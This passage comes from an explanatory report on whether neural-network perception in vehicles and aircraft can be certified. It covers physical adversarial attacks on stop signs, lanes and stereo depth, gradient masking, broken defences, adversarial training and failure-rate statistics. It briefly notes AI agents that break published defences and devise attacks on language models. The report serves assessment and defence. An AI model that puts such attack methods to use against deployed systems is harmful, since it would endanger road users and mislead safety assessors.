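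A missed detection also does not always change what a vehicle does. *Does Physical Adversarial Example Really Matter to Autonomous Driving?* (2023), by Wang and colleagues, judged three attacks on four detectors by the behaviour of the complete driving system, including object tracking, planning and control. None of the earlier stop-sign attacks had any effect at that level. Wang and colleagues then designed an attack that accounted for the vehicle's motion and the sign's changing apparent size, and the rate of traffic violations rose by around 70%. The rest of the system can therefore absorb many errors, but withstanding one attack is little evidence that it will withstand another designed against the whole system. *Experimental Evaluation of Security Attacks on Self-Driving Car Platforms* (2026) also describes work by Sato and colleagues in which patches on the road could make an automated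 lane-centring system leave its lane before a driver could react.

### Stereo cameras and repeating patterns

The most recent physical evidence concerns distance estimates from stereo cameras. A stereo camera has two lenses side by side, and a near object shifts more between the two images than a distant one. If the shift is d pixels, the distance is Z = fB/d, where f is the focal length in pixels and B is the gap between the lenses. To find d, software compares a point x in the left image with candidate points in the right image and picks the shift with the lowest matching cost, C(x, d).

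*DepthVanish* (2025) explains why repeating patterns cause trouble. If a pattern repeats every s pixels, then

C(x, d) ≈ C(x, d + ns) for every whole number n,

because each stripe looks as much like its neighbours as like itself. Suppose fB is 84 and an object is 12 metres away, which makes the true shift 7 pixels. If stripes repeat every 3 pixels and the software matches one stripe to the next, it will find a shift of 10 or 4 pixels and place the object at 8.4 or 21 metres.

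Bhupathiraju, Ishizue and colleagues (2026), in *Illusion of Depth*, showed that an attacker can use simple repeating patterns to control how far away a real obstacle appears. On the ZED2, a commercial stereo camera, the attack made obstacles appear up to 20 metres farther away or 12 metres closer. In a real driving test, half a second of the attack triggered emergency braking in a popular autonomous driving framework. In simulation, the attack worked at up to 40 km/h. According to the University of Florida's *Simple visual patterns can trick AI-powered vehicles and robots, UF research finds* (2026), the researchers projected a checkerboard-like pattern onto the back of a vehicle, which made part of it seem closer than it was.

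They tested three neural networks, a system that combines stereo with lidar, and two widely used matching algorithms, BM and SGBM, which involve no learning. All had a similar weakness, so replacing a network with hand-written code would not have helped here. This counts against the idea that only learned components fail in ways that surprise their makers. The advantage of the hand-written code is that an engineer can point to the matching cost, see that it has several equally good minima, and write a check for that case. Bhupathiraju and colleagues propose a defence of this kind, which uses similarity scores to detect and suppress false depths.

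The pattern can also occur without an attacker. Sara Rampazzi, who led the research, told the university that such errors "can also happen naturally", and the release gives the stripes on a fence as an example. How often they happen is unknown. A repeating pattern doesn't always fool a system. *DepthVanish* reports a test in which a plain repeated patch at 7 metres produced an estimate of 7.1 metres.

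Nobody appears to have publicly traced an accident to an adversarial example. The AI Incident Database entry *Tesla Autopilot's Lane Recognition Allegedly Vulnerable to Adversarial Attacks* concerns a demonstration by researchers at Tencent's Keen Security Lab, and the editors downgraded it from an incident to an "issue" because it did not meet their criteria. The lack of known accidents is some evidence that such attacks are rare. It is weaker evidence that accidental errors of the same kind are rare, because an investigator could recognise one only if the vehicle had saved the images its network received.

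### The case for leaving attackers out

Valentin (2022), in *Towards a Framework for Deep Learning Certification in Safety-Critical Applications*, argues that adversarial examples are irrelevant to certification unless someone is attacking. The main example is a network that estimates an aircraft's position on a runway. Training looks for the network f that minimises the expected loss,

E[L(f(x), y)],

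where the images x and correct answers y are independent draws from a single distribution. An adversarial example does not come from that distribution, because someone found it by searching. If the images in real use are independent draws from the same distribution, adversarial examples will therefore turn up with minimal likelihood or not at all. Valentin concludes that no action is needed without an adversary. Where there is one, the maker should keep the network's details and training data secret and its sensors out of reach. Valentin would also leave formal robustness guarantees out of certification requirements for the time being.

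In *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018) doubt that tiny changes matter much even when there is an attacker. They looked for a real product whose attackers would have to make changes nobody could notice, and found no compelling case. Someone who wants cars to miss a stop sign can put a bag over it or knock it down, which always works and requires no knowledge of machine learning. Signs also blow over in the wind, and some junctions lack the sign they should have, so a self-driving car must handle a missing sign safely even if nobody attacks.

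This argument is persuasive for signs, but less so for obstacles. Engineers can design a car to approach an unmarked junction carefully, but not to avoid a pedestrian whom none of its sensors detects.

Gilmer and colleagues also describe a "test set attack", in which the attacker changes nothing and hopes the network misclassifies an ordinary image. Training a network to resist small perturbations often increases its errors on ordinary images, so this attack succeeds more often. They therefore think a sign classifier that resists tiny changes better but misreads more unaltered signs is not obviously an improvement.

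Ian Goodfellow, a co-author of this paper as well as of the panda paper, set out a different view within it. Under attack, Goodfellow argues, the frequency of errors on ordinary inputs is not all that counts. It also matters whether errors are easy to find, easy to repeat and common to many models. The choice of network should then depend on how often an attacker will be present. Suppose a hardened network loses accuracy a on ordinary inputs and gains accuracy b on attacked ones. It makes fewer errors overall only if the share p of attacked inputs satisfies

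p·b > (1 − p)·a, or p > a/(a + b).

In a comparison that Gilmer and colleagues reproduce, one hardened network was worth using only if attackers were present at least 7.1% of the time. That rate is plausible for a spam filter but hard to believe for a runway camera. However, the comparison counts all errors equally, while an attacker can choose the moment when an error does the most harm.

### What errors in random noise imply

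Gilmer also co-wrote the main reply to the view that adversarial examples are unrelated to ordinary failures. That reply, *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise* (Ford, Gilmer and colleagues, 2019), shows that random errors imply adversarial ones.

Take an image at distance d from a flat decision boundary, and suppose the network gets everything beyond the boundary wrong. Now add Gaussian noise, meaning an independent random number with standard deviation σ for every value in the image. Only the part of the noise that points straight at the boundary can carry the image across. In any number of dimensions, that part is itself a Gaussian random number with standard deviation σ. The error rate μ is the probability that it exceeds d:

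μ = Φ(−d/σ), and therefore d = −σ · Φ⁻¹(μ),

where Φ(t) is the probability that a standard normal random number is below t.

Suppose the network gets 1% of noisy versions of an image wrong when σ = 0.1, on a scale from 0 to 1. Φ⁻¹(0.01) is −2.33, so the nearest error is 2.33σ, or about 0.23, from the original. The typical length of the noise is σ√n, which for a 224-by-224 colour image is 0.1 × √150,528, or about 38.8. A typical noisy version is therefore almost 170 times as far from the original as the nearest error is. The noise changes each value by about 25 brightness steps, which is easy to see. A change of length 0.23 spread evenly over the image would change each value by about 0.15 of a step.

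In three dimensions the same noise would have a typical length of only 0.17, and an error at a distance of 0.23 would not be surprising. The gap comes from the number of dimensions. If the boundary is roughly flat, a 1% error rate in heavy noise means that errors lie extremely close to the clean image, although an engineer may take it as a sign that the network is nearly robust.

Decision boundaries of real networks are not flat, so Ford and colleagues tested the prediction. For each test image, they found the noise level at which the network misclassified 1% of noisy copies, and used PGD to search for the nearest error. On both CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, a much larger collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, most images lay close to the predicted line. For example, when they added noise with σ = 0.08 to a picture of a panda, an ImageNet network classified 0.1% of the noisy copies as a miniature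 poodle. If the boundary were flat, the nearest "poodle" error would be at a distance of 0.246, and PGD found one at 0.189. When the search accepted any wrong class, it found an error at 0.024.

They also use the Gaussian isoperimetric inequality, which needs no assumption about the shape of the boundary. If the error rate in noise, μ, is below one half, then the median distance from a noisy image to its nearest error is at most −σ · Φ⁻¹(μ). With the numbers above, at least half of noisy images lie within 0.23 of an error. No training method can avoid this without reducing the error rate in noise. The theorem covers only noisy images, so for clean images the argument still depends on boundaries being roughly flat.

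A network that makes errors in random noise will almost certainly have adversarial examples too. Anyone who argues that a network is safe against chance but not against attackers must check how it performs in noise, because errors there would undermine the claim that it is safe against chance.

### Stable under noise, open to attack

Robustness to random perturbations does not imply robustness to directed attacks. The small networks in Sutton's talk withstood nearly all random perturbations but were vulnerable to directed attacks. One network correctly classified pictures of an aeroplane and a cat. Of 2,000 random perturbations of each picture, 4 caused an error for the aeroplane and 83 for the cat. The changes to the cat reached 1.6 on a scale where black is 0 and white is 1, so they nearly obliterated the picture.

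Sutton, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *How Adversarial Attacks Can Disrupt Seemingly Stable Accurate Classifiers*, explain this with the same flat boundary that Ford and colleagues use. If the nearest error is at distance ε and the perturbation is a random point in a ball of radius δ around the image, the probability of an error is at most

½ (1 − ε²/δ²)^(n/2).

For n = 150,528 and random changes up to ten times as large as the smallest attack, this probability is about 10⁻³²⁹. Testing with random noise of that size would in practice never find the weakness.

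The two results do not conflict, since they concern noise of different lengths. In the example from Ford and colleagues, the noise was about 167 times as long as the distance to the nearest error. At that ratio, the bound of Sutton and colleagues is about 3%, which is consistent with the 1% error rate. If the nearest error stays at 0.23 but σ falls from 0.1 to 0.02, which is still about five brightness steps, the flat model gives an error rate of roughly one in 10³¹. No fleet of vehicles would ever encounter such an error by chance, though an attacker could find it in seconds. This calculation is the best support for Valentin's position.

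Experiments on full-sized networks gave partly similar results. Sutton and colleagues attacked ResNet50, a widely used ImageNet classifier, and succeeded on 94.2% of the images. When they repeated the random test with perturbations up to ten times the length of the smallest attack they had found, only 2.5% of the vulnerable images produced any error. For VGG19, another network, the figures were 97.07% and 1.4%.

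But these percentages, though small by everyday standards, are higher than the flat model predicts. Under that model, none of the ImageNet images should have failed. For the small CIFAR-10 networks, the bound allows at most about 0.02% of images to fail in 2,000 tries at ten times the attack's length, but 40.57% did. Either the attacks missed closer errors, or the boundaries curve around the images on several sides. An applicant therefore cannot use the distance to the nearest known adversarial example to calculate how rare accidental errors will be, and can only learn the error rate in noise by measuring it.

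### Weather, compression and unusual scenes

Random noise is a convenient but not very realistic model of how images degrade by chance. Fog, blur and sun glare change many pixels together, in patterns that noise almost never produces. Ford and colleagues used ImageNet-C, a benchmark of photographs with simulated corruptions at five levels of severity, to compare an Inception v3 network trained in the ordinary way with one trained on noisy images.

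| Corruption | Accuracy, ordinary training | Accuracy, trained with noise |
|---|---|---|
| Gaussian noise | 40.3% | 67.5% |
| Glass blur | 26.4% | 39.4% |
| Pixelation | 42.8% | 51.8% |
| Fog | 60.0% | 54.0% |
| Contrast | 45.2% | 39.0% |

These corruptions cause far more errors than an authority could accept, even though no one chose them to fool a particular network. Training with noise reduced errors on several of them but increased errors on fog and contrast changes. On CIFAR-10, training on attacked images also reduced accuracy under the most severe contrast change, from 85% for an ordinary network to 55%. Robustness to small attacks is therefore a poor substitute for tests in the conditions a vehicle will meet.

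An even smaller natural change, the JPEG compression routinely used to store pictures, can produce errors that look much like adversarial examples. Inception v3, after training with noise, classified 57% of images correctly under the heaviest Gaussian noise. Accuracy fell to 10% when Ford and colleagues instead used the benchmark's published files, which contain the same kind of noisy images after JPEG compression. In one example, the network's answer changed from "space shuttle" with 99% confidence to "submarine" with 52%, though a person can hardly see the difference between the two versions.

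Some scenes are difficult without any corruption. *3D Visual Illusion Depth Estimation* (2025) tested networks that estimate distance on pictures, replayed video and similar illusions. Networks that work from a single image performed badly on them, while methods that match two views did much better. Repeating stripes can confuse stereo matching, so the weaknesses depend on the design. Gilmer and colleagues mention pedestrians wearing shirts printed with road signs. They also cite work by Rosenfeld in which moving one object around in the background occasionally made a detector miss or mislabel other objects.

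Attacks and bad conditions can also occur together. *On the Assessment of Sensitivity of Autonomous Vehicle Perception* (2026) describes a run in which a vehicle approached an altered stop sign and its perception system was too erratic to be usable within the safety margin. The system did no better in another run that added severe sun glare. These individual cases don't show how often such failures occur.

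*Safety Concerns and Mitigation Approaches Regarding the Use of Deep Learning* (Willers, Sudholt and colleagues, 2020), written by engineers at the car-parts maker Bosch, lists noise, weather, rotations and attacks under a single concern, "brittleness", and treats rare critical situations as a separate one. Capturing such situations by chance would take an impractical amount of driving, and staging them makes the test set unrepresentative of ordinary traffic. It is also hard to know which situations to stage, because a scene that looks ordinary to an engineer may be unusual as a pattern of pixels.

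Willers and colleagues point out that standard accuracy measures can also make a network look more dangerous than it is, because they count every error equally. If the network misses a pedestrian 500 metres away while the car is travelling at 30 km/h, that error counts as much as missing one directly in front of the car.

Calling AI systems "brittle" can mislead. Lohn (2020), in *Estimating the Brittleness of AI*, takes the word to mean that a system works well within some limits and breaks easily outside them, and disputes both parts. In Lohn's experiments, performance fell gradually as inputs became less familiar, sometimes at a rate similar to people's. But the networks were not reliable enough even on familiar inputs. The best ImageNet classifiers of the time were wrong on more than one image in ten. The least demanding limit on failures in aviation is roughly one per thousand hours.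 To stay below that, a component that processes ten images a second would need an accuracy of 99.999997%. Not every component has to be this accurate, because, as Lohn notes, a system can be more reliable than its parts. Still, the size of the gap suggests that ordinary errors are a larger obstacle to certification than adversarial ones.

### What brittleness is evidence of

The share of images near which a search finds an adversarial example, even if it is 94%, doesn't measure how many errors a network will make per hour, because the search ignores how likely each altered image is to occur. Goodfellow gives an extreme case in the paper with Gilmer. Most images that the one-step attack produces fool an undefended network, but these images take up no volume in the space of possible images, so random sampling would never find one. If an authority rejected a runway detector solely because someone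 had found adversarial examples, it would have no evidence that the detector fails often in service.

Brittleness is much better evidence about what one can infer from a test. Engineers normally assume that a component behaves similarly in similar conditions, so if a bracket holds at 10 kilograms and at 12, nobody tests it at 11. Adversarial examples show that engineers can't assume this of a network when "similar" means that two images look alike to a person. A correct answer on a test image is evidence about other images from the same source, but only weak evidence about an image that merely looks the same. The JPEG result shows that this can matter even without an attacker.

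Valentin's argument allows for this, since it assumes that the images in use come from the same distribution as those in training. But the whole safety argument then depends on that assumption, which fails if the camera ages, if a supplier changes the compression software, or if the aircraft flies to an airport with unfamiliar markings. If Ilyas and colleagues are right that networks rely on useful patterns people cannot see, engineers will also have trouble predicting which of these changes matter. An applicant who wants to leave attackers out must therefore describe the operational profile (the probability distribution of inputs the system will receive in use) and show that the test images represent it.

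Where an attack is credible, an adversarial example that works on the real product is direct evidence of a hazard, even if the attack's average success rate across products is low. Two of the attacks made stop-sign recognition fail every time in one of the four commercial cars, and that car's maker needed to know this regardless of how the other three performed.

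## Can attack tests and better training show that the weakness is gone?

An applicant who knows about adversarial examples can train a network to resist them, attack it, and report that the attack failed. This is weaker evidence than it looks. A network is robust at an image only if no change within the budget makes it wrong, and an attack tries very few of those changes. Take a CIFAR-10 photograph, with its 3,072 values, and a budget of 8/255. In an ordinary image file each value can move by up to eight steps either way, which allows up to 17³⁰⁷², or about 10³⁷⁸⁰, versions of the photograph. A PGD run of 1,000 steps looks at 1,000 of them. If it misses an error, the image counts as robust, and therefore

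true robust accuracy ≤ robust accuracy measured with any particular attack.

Adding another attack to a test can lower a model's measured robustness but never raise it. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) points out that one successful attack is enough to refute a defence, while the defence's designer has to show that no attack can succeed.

### Masked gradients

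PGD needs a gradient that points towards errors. If the gradient is zero, wrong or random, the search fails, and the measured robust accuracy is high even though the errors are still there. Researchers call this gradient masking.

Suppose a designer rounds every pixel value to the nearest tenth before passing the image to the network. The rounded value is constant except where it jumps from one tenth to the next, so the gradient with respect to the original image is zero. PGD follows that gradient, so it leaves the image unchanged, and measured robust accuracy equals ordinary accuracy. But 0.449 rounds to 0.4 and 0.451 rounds to 0.5, so a change of 0.002 can become a change of 0.1. If pixel values are evenly spread, an attacker allowed to change each one by up to 8/255, or about 0.031, can push about 31% of them across a jump in whichever direction is useful. Each of those values changes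 by 0.1 after rounding, so the average change is still 0.031 and the rounding has not protected the network.

An attacker who knows about the rounding can get around it easily. Athalye and colleagues run the defended network as usual but compute the gradient as if the rounding left the image unchanged. If a defence transforms the image at random, they average the gradient over many random transformations. Some defences pass the image through a long loop of computations, which makes the gradient shrink to nothing or explode. In those cases, they rewrite the problem in other variables so that the search avoids the loop.

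They also list five signs of masking. A one-step attack does better than PGD, or an attack without access to the gradient does better than one with it. Random sampling finds errors that PGD missed. Allowing larger changes to the image does not help the attacker. Finally, an attack allowed unlimited changes fails on some images, even though it could replace the panda with a photograph of a gibbon. Many researchers came to treat the absence of these signs as proof that a defence was sound. Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022), in *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security*, warn that it is not proof, because some defences mask gradients without showing these signs.

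### The record of broken defences

Carlini and Wagner reported in 2017 that they could evade ten methods for detecting adversarial examples, as *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026) recounts. They used adaptive attacks, which are designed for the specific defence being tested. Against a detector, the attacker can search for a change to the input that fools the classifier without triggering the detector.

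Athalye and colleagues then examined nine defences accepted at ICLR 2018, a leading machine-learning conference. Their designers claimed that all nine could withstand an attacker with full knowledge of the network, and none came with a proof. Seven relied on masked gradients, and Athalye and colleagues broke six of these completely and one partly. Accuracy under attack fell to 0% for four of them. The other two defences trained the network on adversarial examples. One of these, by Madry and colleagues, kept 47% accuracy under attack on CIFAR-10, in line with what its designers had claimed.

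Researchers learned to test defences with adaptive attacks. Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues report in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020) that the share of defences tested this way rose from almost none in 2017 to a third in 2018 and nearly all by 2020. Yet they chose thirteen recent defences from leading conferences and broke every one. Most of the defences gave no protection at all. The attacks needed no new techniques and were simpler than the ones the designers had tried. The designers had often reused an attack built for an earlier defence, or had the search maximise a quantity that could grow large without the network making a mistake. All but one team acknowledged that the attacks worked, and the remaining team did not reply.

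Tramèr and colleagues picked their thirteen defences to illustrate different ideas, so breaking all thirteen doesn't give a failure rate for defences in general. But the defences were peer-reviewed and had passed adaptive tests by people who understood them well. A regulator reading a supplier's test report would usually have less evidence.

Tramèr and colleagues also claimed that adaptive attacks cannot be automated, which now looks too strong. In *AutoAdvExBench*, Carlini, Rando and colleagues (2025) count more than thirty published defences that later analysis showed to be ineffective, and they built a benchmark to measure whether AI agents can do this kind of analysis. They began with 211 papers that described a defence and supplied code, but could run the code from only 46, which yielded 51 defences. An agent receives the code and 1,000 images, and breaks a defence if it cuts accuracy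 to less than half its original value within the budget.

The agent has to get the network running, obtain a gradient, try a single step, and then extend it to many steps. Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet completed these stages for 31, 22, 13 and 11 of the 51 defences, respectively. Masked gradients stopped it at the last stage, because it never worked out how to repair them. In the version published later that year, *AutoAdvExBench* (Carlini, Debenedetti and colleagues, 2025), several agents together broke 37% of the 51, and 87% of a set of defences rewritten as homework exercises. A perfect score is probably impossible, since some of the defences may work. Carlini and colleagues also caution that breaking a defence in the benchmark does not prove it ineffective, because they may have run it with poor settings.

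Those agents ran on models from 2024 and 2025, well behind current ones, and in the first version an attempt cost between $0.51 and $3.74 per defence. Agents have also begun to invent attacks. In *Claudini* (2026), they devised algorithms that outperformed more than thirty existing methods of attacking language models. Testing a defence no longer depends on a specialist taking an interest in it, so a supplier who has not tried such agents has skipped a cheap test.

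### Training on attacked images

Adversarial training, the method that survived in 2018, changes what the network learns instead of obstructing the attack. Ordinary training picks the weights θ that minimise the average loss on the training images. Adversarial training minimises the average of the worst loss that an attacker can cause:

min over θ of E[ max over ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε of L(f_θ(x + δ), y) ].

The software alternates between the two halves of the problem.

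1. It takes a batch of labelled images and runs PGD on each, using the network's current weights. In a common recipe for CIFAR-10, PGD takes ten steps of 2/255 within a budget of 8/255.
2. It computes the loss on the attacked images, keeping the correct labels.
3. It adjusts the weights slightly to reduce that loss, then takes the next batch and attacks again, since the old attacks no longer fit the new weights.

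For a linear classifier one can solve the inner half exactly. With labels y = ±1, the worst change lowers y(w·x) by ε‖w‖₁, so training minimises the average of

log(1 + exp(−(y(w·x) − ε‖w‖₁))).

Only the part of a correct score that exceeds ε‖w‖₁ now counts. Each weight on a faint pattern adds to this penalty, so dropping patterns weaker than the budget ε lowers the training loss. This fits the account by Ilyas and colleagues, in which ordinary training keeps such patterns because they are useful.

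In a deep network, projected gradient descent (PGD) only estimates the highest loss that an allowed perturbation can cause, and it never overestimates it. The training loss can therefore fall either because the network has become robust or because high-loss perturbations have become harder for PGD to find. Tramèr and colleagues found that many defences that combined adversarial training with another idea were less robust than adversarial training alone, because the attack used in training was too weak.

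Even when adversarial training works, it protects against a narrow range of attacks. *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* describes the method as still robust in tests, but notes that it scales poorly and does not carry over to other kinds of change. A network trained against small changes to every pixel may still fail when an attacker alters a few pixels a lot. Other training methods aim instead for provable robustness.

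### AutoAttack and the current scores

Researchers needed a common test so that designers could not choose a weak attack for their own defence. AutoAttack, by Croce and Hein, runs four attacks with fixed settings. Two are improved versions of PGD, one looks for the smallest change that causes an error, and one searches at random without using gradients, so masking them does not stop it. An image counts as robust only if all four attacks fail. When Croce and Hein applied AutoAttack to published defences, almost all of the robust accuracies were lower than the original papers had reported.

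RobustBench is a public leaderboard based on AutoAttack. Its rules exclude designs that merely make gradients useless, and its maintainers invite outsiders to submit adaptive attacks on the listed networks. Both precautions are necessary because a designer can tune a defence to any fixed test.

*VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compared all 186 robust networks on the leaderboard with ordinary ones. The table shows the most robust network for each dataset under the maximum-change measure.

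| Dataset | Budget | Robust accuracy | Same network, unaltered images | Best ordinary network, unaltered images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | 75.28% | 93.6% | 99.5% |
| CIFAR-100 | 8/255 | 44.78% | 75.13% | 96.08% |
| ImageNet | 4/255 | 62.12% | 78.80% | 91.0% |

The CIFAR-10 score has improved from 47% in 2018, but the newest network on the leaderboard dates from 2024. On ImageNet, adversarial training of a very large network on web-scale data has beaten an earlier record by 11.4 points, which puts it above the leaderboard's best.

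The leading network therefore misclassifies about a quarter of CIFAR-10 test images, either unaltered or after a change within the budget. It also makes nearly thirteen times as many errors on unaltered images as the best ordinary network. Part of that difference comes from network design. When Bunzel compared robust networks with ordinary ones of the same or a similar design, the robust networks were on average 7.6 points less accurate on CIFAR-10 and 8.5 points less accurate on ImageNet.

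Goodfellow's break-even rule gives a rough estimate of when the exchange is worthwhile. If the best ordinary network gets every attacked image wrong, the robust one makes fewer errors overall only when attackers have altered more than 5.9/(5.9 + 75.28), or 7.3%, of the images on CIFAR-10. On ImageNet the figure is 16.4%. Both are above the 7.1% share that was already hard to believe for a runway camera.

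### Would a larger network close the gap?

Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, tried to predict how far adversarial training can go on CIFAR-10. They trained networks with 6 to 316 million weights on 5 to 100 million computer-generated images and fitted a formula to the losses:

L = A/N^α + B/D^β + E,

where N is the number of weights and D the number of images. The first two terms shrink as the network and the dataset grow. E is the loss that remains however large they become, and it depends on how realistic the generated images are.

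They used the formula to allocate computing power efficiently and reached 74% robust accuracy under AutoAttack, a record at the time. The same formula predicts that robust accuracy will rise slowly and level off near 90%. Matching human performance would take about 10³⁰ arithmetic operations, roughly a billion times as many as their best network needed. That many operations would take 25,000 high-end chips about 3,000 years.

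They then showed people the attacked images that had fooled their best network, and estimated that human accuracy on attacked images is also only about 90%. In roughly one case in ten, the attack had changed the picture so much that the original label no longer fitted. One "horse", for example, no longer looked like a horse to people. Because people get these images wrong too, they are not adversarial examples in the usual sense. The test is flawed because it relies on the assumption that no change of 8/255 can alter what a tiny picture shows.

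The human study was small, and an extrapolation across nine orders of magnitude could easily be wrong. The extrapolation also assumes that the training method stays the same, though Bartoldson and colleagues call for better algorithms and network designs. Still, the result makes it hard to argue that the weakness will disappear as networks grow. An applicant who promises near-perfect robust accuracy on such images would need a breakthrough, or else is relying on a faulty test.

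### Attacks as a measure of failure rates

In a 2023 study, Charles Meyers and two colleagues tried to use attacks, which look for the worst case, to estimate how often a network could fail in service. They trained ResNet networks on CIFAR-10, and a simpler network on handwritten digits, with a wide range of defences and settings. Then they ran many attacks on 100 images per network and divided the number of errors by the seconds of computing time. They treated the result as an upper bound on the failure rate in adverse but ordinary conditions such as dust or lens flare, and the error rate on unaltered images as a lower bound. For CIFAR-10 this put the true rate between about 10⁻⁴ and 10² failures per second. The limits they took from safety standards were 10⁻⁶ for any harm and 10⁻⁹ where lives are at stake, so they judged every configuration unfit. Meyers repeats the verdict in *Trustworthy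 Machine Learning* (2025), writing that such systems fail safety-critical standards "by a wide margin".

The attacks do not justify rejecting the network. The true rate could still be below the limit when the upper bound is above it, so rejecting a network requires a lower bound above the limit. The upper bound may also be too low. The attacks were not the strongest possible, according to the study, and fog or a new camera can change an image by far more than the attack budget allows.

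Dividing by computing time causes a further problem. The study notes that faster hardware would raise the failure rate, since the same network would then make its mistakes sooner. For a vehicle, a more useful rate is

λ = r · q · h,

where r is the number of images per second in service, q the probability of an error on such an image, and h the share of errors that lead to a dangerous failure. The study cites an accuracy of 99.83% on unaltered CIFAR-10 images. At ten images a second, that means 0.017 errors per second, or about one a minute. To stay below 10⁻⁶ dangerous failures per second, the rest of the system would have to absorb all but one error in 17,000.

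So the verdict on these networks is probably right, but their ordinary errors are enough to establish it. The cited accuracy is also suspiciously high, since the best figure in Bunzel's comparison is 99.5%. A lower accuracy would strengthen the case against the networks.

### What a failed attack is worth

A successful attack disproves a claim of robustness, because anyone can run the network on the altered image and see the wrong answer. A failed attack is strong evidence of robustness only if the attack would probably have broken a bad defence. Suppose an assessor thinks that one proposed defence in ten really works, and that 80% of the others would pass their designers' own tests. After a pass, the probability that the defence works rises from 10% to 0.1/(0.1 + 0.9 × 0.8), or about 12%. If only 20% of the bad defences would survive a stronger test, passing that test raises the probability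 from 10% to about 36%. These percentages are invented, but the record up to 2020 suggests that the designers' own tests were of the weaker kind.

Failed attacks are stronger evidence of robustness when many people with a reason to succeed have tried them. Adversarial training has withstood such attempts since 2018, which is good evidence that its benefit is real. But the accuracy claim that has survived is only about 75% on attacked CIFAR-10 images, which is too low to certify a component.

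Attack tests are therefore most useful early, for rejecting a bad component before anyone spends money on slower kinds of evidence. They work best when the attackers are independent of the supplier and have the model's weights and code. If the supplier withholds the weights, the assessor has to rely on attacks transferred from other models or on repeated queries, and a pass is then even weaker evidence that the weakness is gone.

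## How much failure-free operation would prove a component safe enough?

Instead of attacking a component, a supplier can run it in ordinary conditions and count the failures. This requires neither the network's weights nor a perturbation budget, and it measures how often the component fails in use, which is what an authority most wants to know. But for the most critical functions, showing that the failure rate is low enough would take many times longer than recorded history.

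### The 3/n bound

Suppose a component fails on each trial with probability p, whatever happened on the other trials. A trial could be a landing, a mile or an hour. The probability of n trials in a row without a failure is

(1 − p)ⁿ ≈ e^(−np).

Statisticians usually rule out any p that would give such a clean run less than a 5% chance. At the borderline, e^(−np) = 0.05, so np = ln 20, which is very nearly 3. After n trials without a failure, therefore,

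p < 3/n, with 95% confidence.

If a system completes 3,000 landings without a failure, we can say with 95% confidence that its failure rate is below about one in a thousand, which is 3 divided by the number of landings. The 3 becomes 4.7 if there is one failure, 6.3 if there are two and 7.8 if there are three. The 95% means that if the true rate were above the bound, we would see so few failures at most 5% of the time. It doesn't mean that the rate has a 95% probability of being below the bound.

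Aviation's strictest target is one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours. Showing that a component meets this target through failure-free operation alone would require a single aircraft to fly for 3 billion hours without such a failure, or about 342,000 years. A thousand aircraft flying day and night would need 342 years.

The target is not too strict. Littlewood and Strigini (1993) calculate in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* that a system that just meets it has about a 10% chance of failing at least once in a fleet of 1,000 aircraft over 30 years, and each aircraft has many such systems.

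### Two arguments from 1993

Butler and Finelli (1993), in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, calculated how long testers would have to wait to see one failure. They required a failure probability of 10⁻⁹ over a ten-hour flight, ten times stricter than the target above. The wait would average 1.1 million years with one copy of the system on test, and 114 years with 10,000 copies. They thought testers could rarely afford more than ten copies.

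They also considered having engineers fix each bug as it appears and extrapolate the improvement. In one experimental program, the probability of failure per input fell from 0.98 after the first fix to 0.0008 after the sixth, roughly a straight line on a logarithmic scale. A system that handles ten inputs a second would need a failure probability of 2.8 × 10⁻¹⁵ per input. If the line continued that far, engineers would have to remove 23 bugs, and the last would take about 340,000 years to appear. Testing faster than real time helps only when a system seldom receives an input. With one input a day and a tenth of a second per test, the expected test time drops to 1.3 years, but a flight-control computer receives at least ten inputs a second.

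Littlewood and Strigini looked at what a clean record says about the future. An observer who knows nothing else about a program, and has watched it run for t₀ hours without failing, should expect it to survive another t hours with probability

t₀/(t₀ + t).

After 1,000 hours without failure, a component has an even chance of running another 1,000 without failure. To have an even chance of surviving a billion hours, it must first run for a billion without failing. Littlewood and Strigini also found that debugging brings diminishing returns. Between the 40th and 130th failures in tests of a command and control system, the estimated time to the next failure rose from 289 to 1,054, while the total test time rose from 6,380 to 74,364. The bugs that cause frequent failures appear first, so the remaining bugs take longer to find.

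Both papers are about ordinary software, so the argument that testing takes too long also applies to code that authorities already accept. The aviation figure of 10⁻⁹ excludes software faults, and authorities judge software by how its developers built and checked it. In *“Validation of ultra-high dependability…” – 20 years on*, Littlewood and Strigini (2011) repeat their earlier summary of this practice, which is that authorities require a very low failure probability and then, because nobody can demonstrate it, accept other evidence that is insufficient. A neural network supplier can fairly ask why its product should face a test that no flight software has passed. The best answer is that there are other grounds for confidence in flight software, such as requirements that an auditor can trace to the code.

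Littlewood and Strigini did not set a fixed limit either. Others often credit them with one, such as 10⁻⁴ or 10⁻⁵ failures per demand, but in 2011 they denied having proposed any. How low a failure rate one can demonstrate depends on the system and on how much testing someone will pay for.

### A more modest target

Road deaths are a far easier target, because human drivers cause so many. A 2016 study by the RAND Corporation, a research institute, estimated how far driverless cars would have to travel to show that they were at least as safe as human drivers. Zhao, Robu and colleagues (2019) give the figures in *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing*. Americans suffered 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles driven in 2013, so the cars would have to drive 3/(1.09 × 10⁻⁸), or about 275 million, miles without a death. A hundred cars driving day and night at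 25 mph would take twelve and a half years to cover that distance.

A car that caused deaths at half the human rate could easily fail this test. It would cause an average of 1.5 deaths over that distance and have only a 22% chance of causing none.

### Where the assumptions fail

The bound holds if the trials are drawn independently from the operational profile and neither the component nor the world changes between testing and use.

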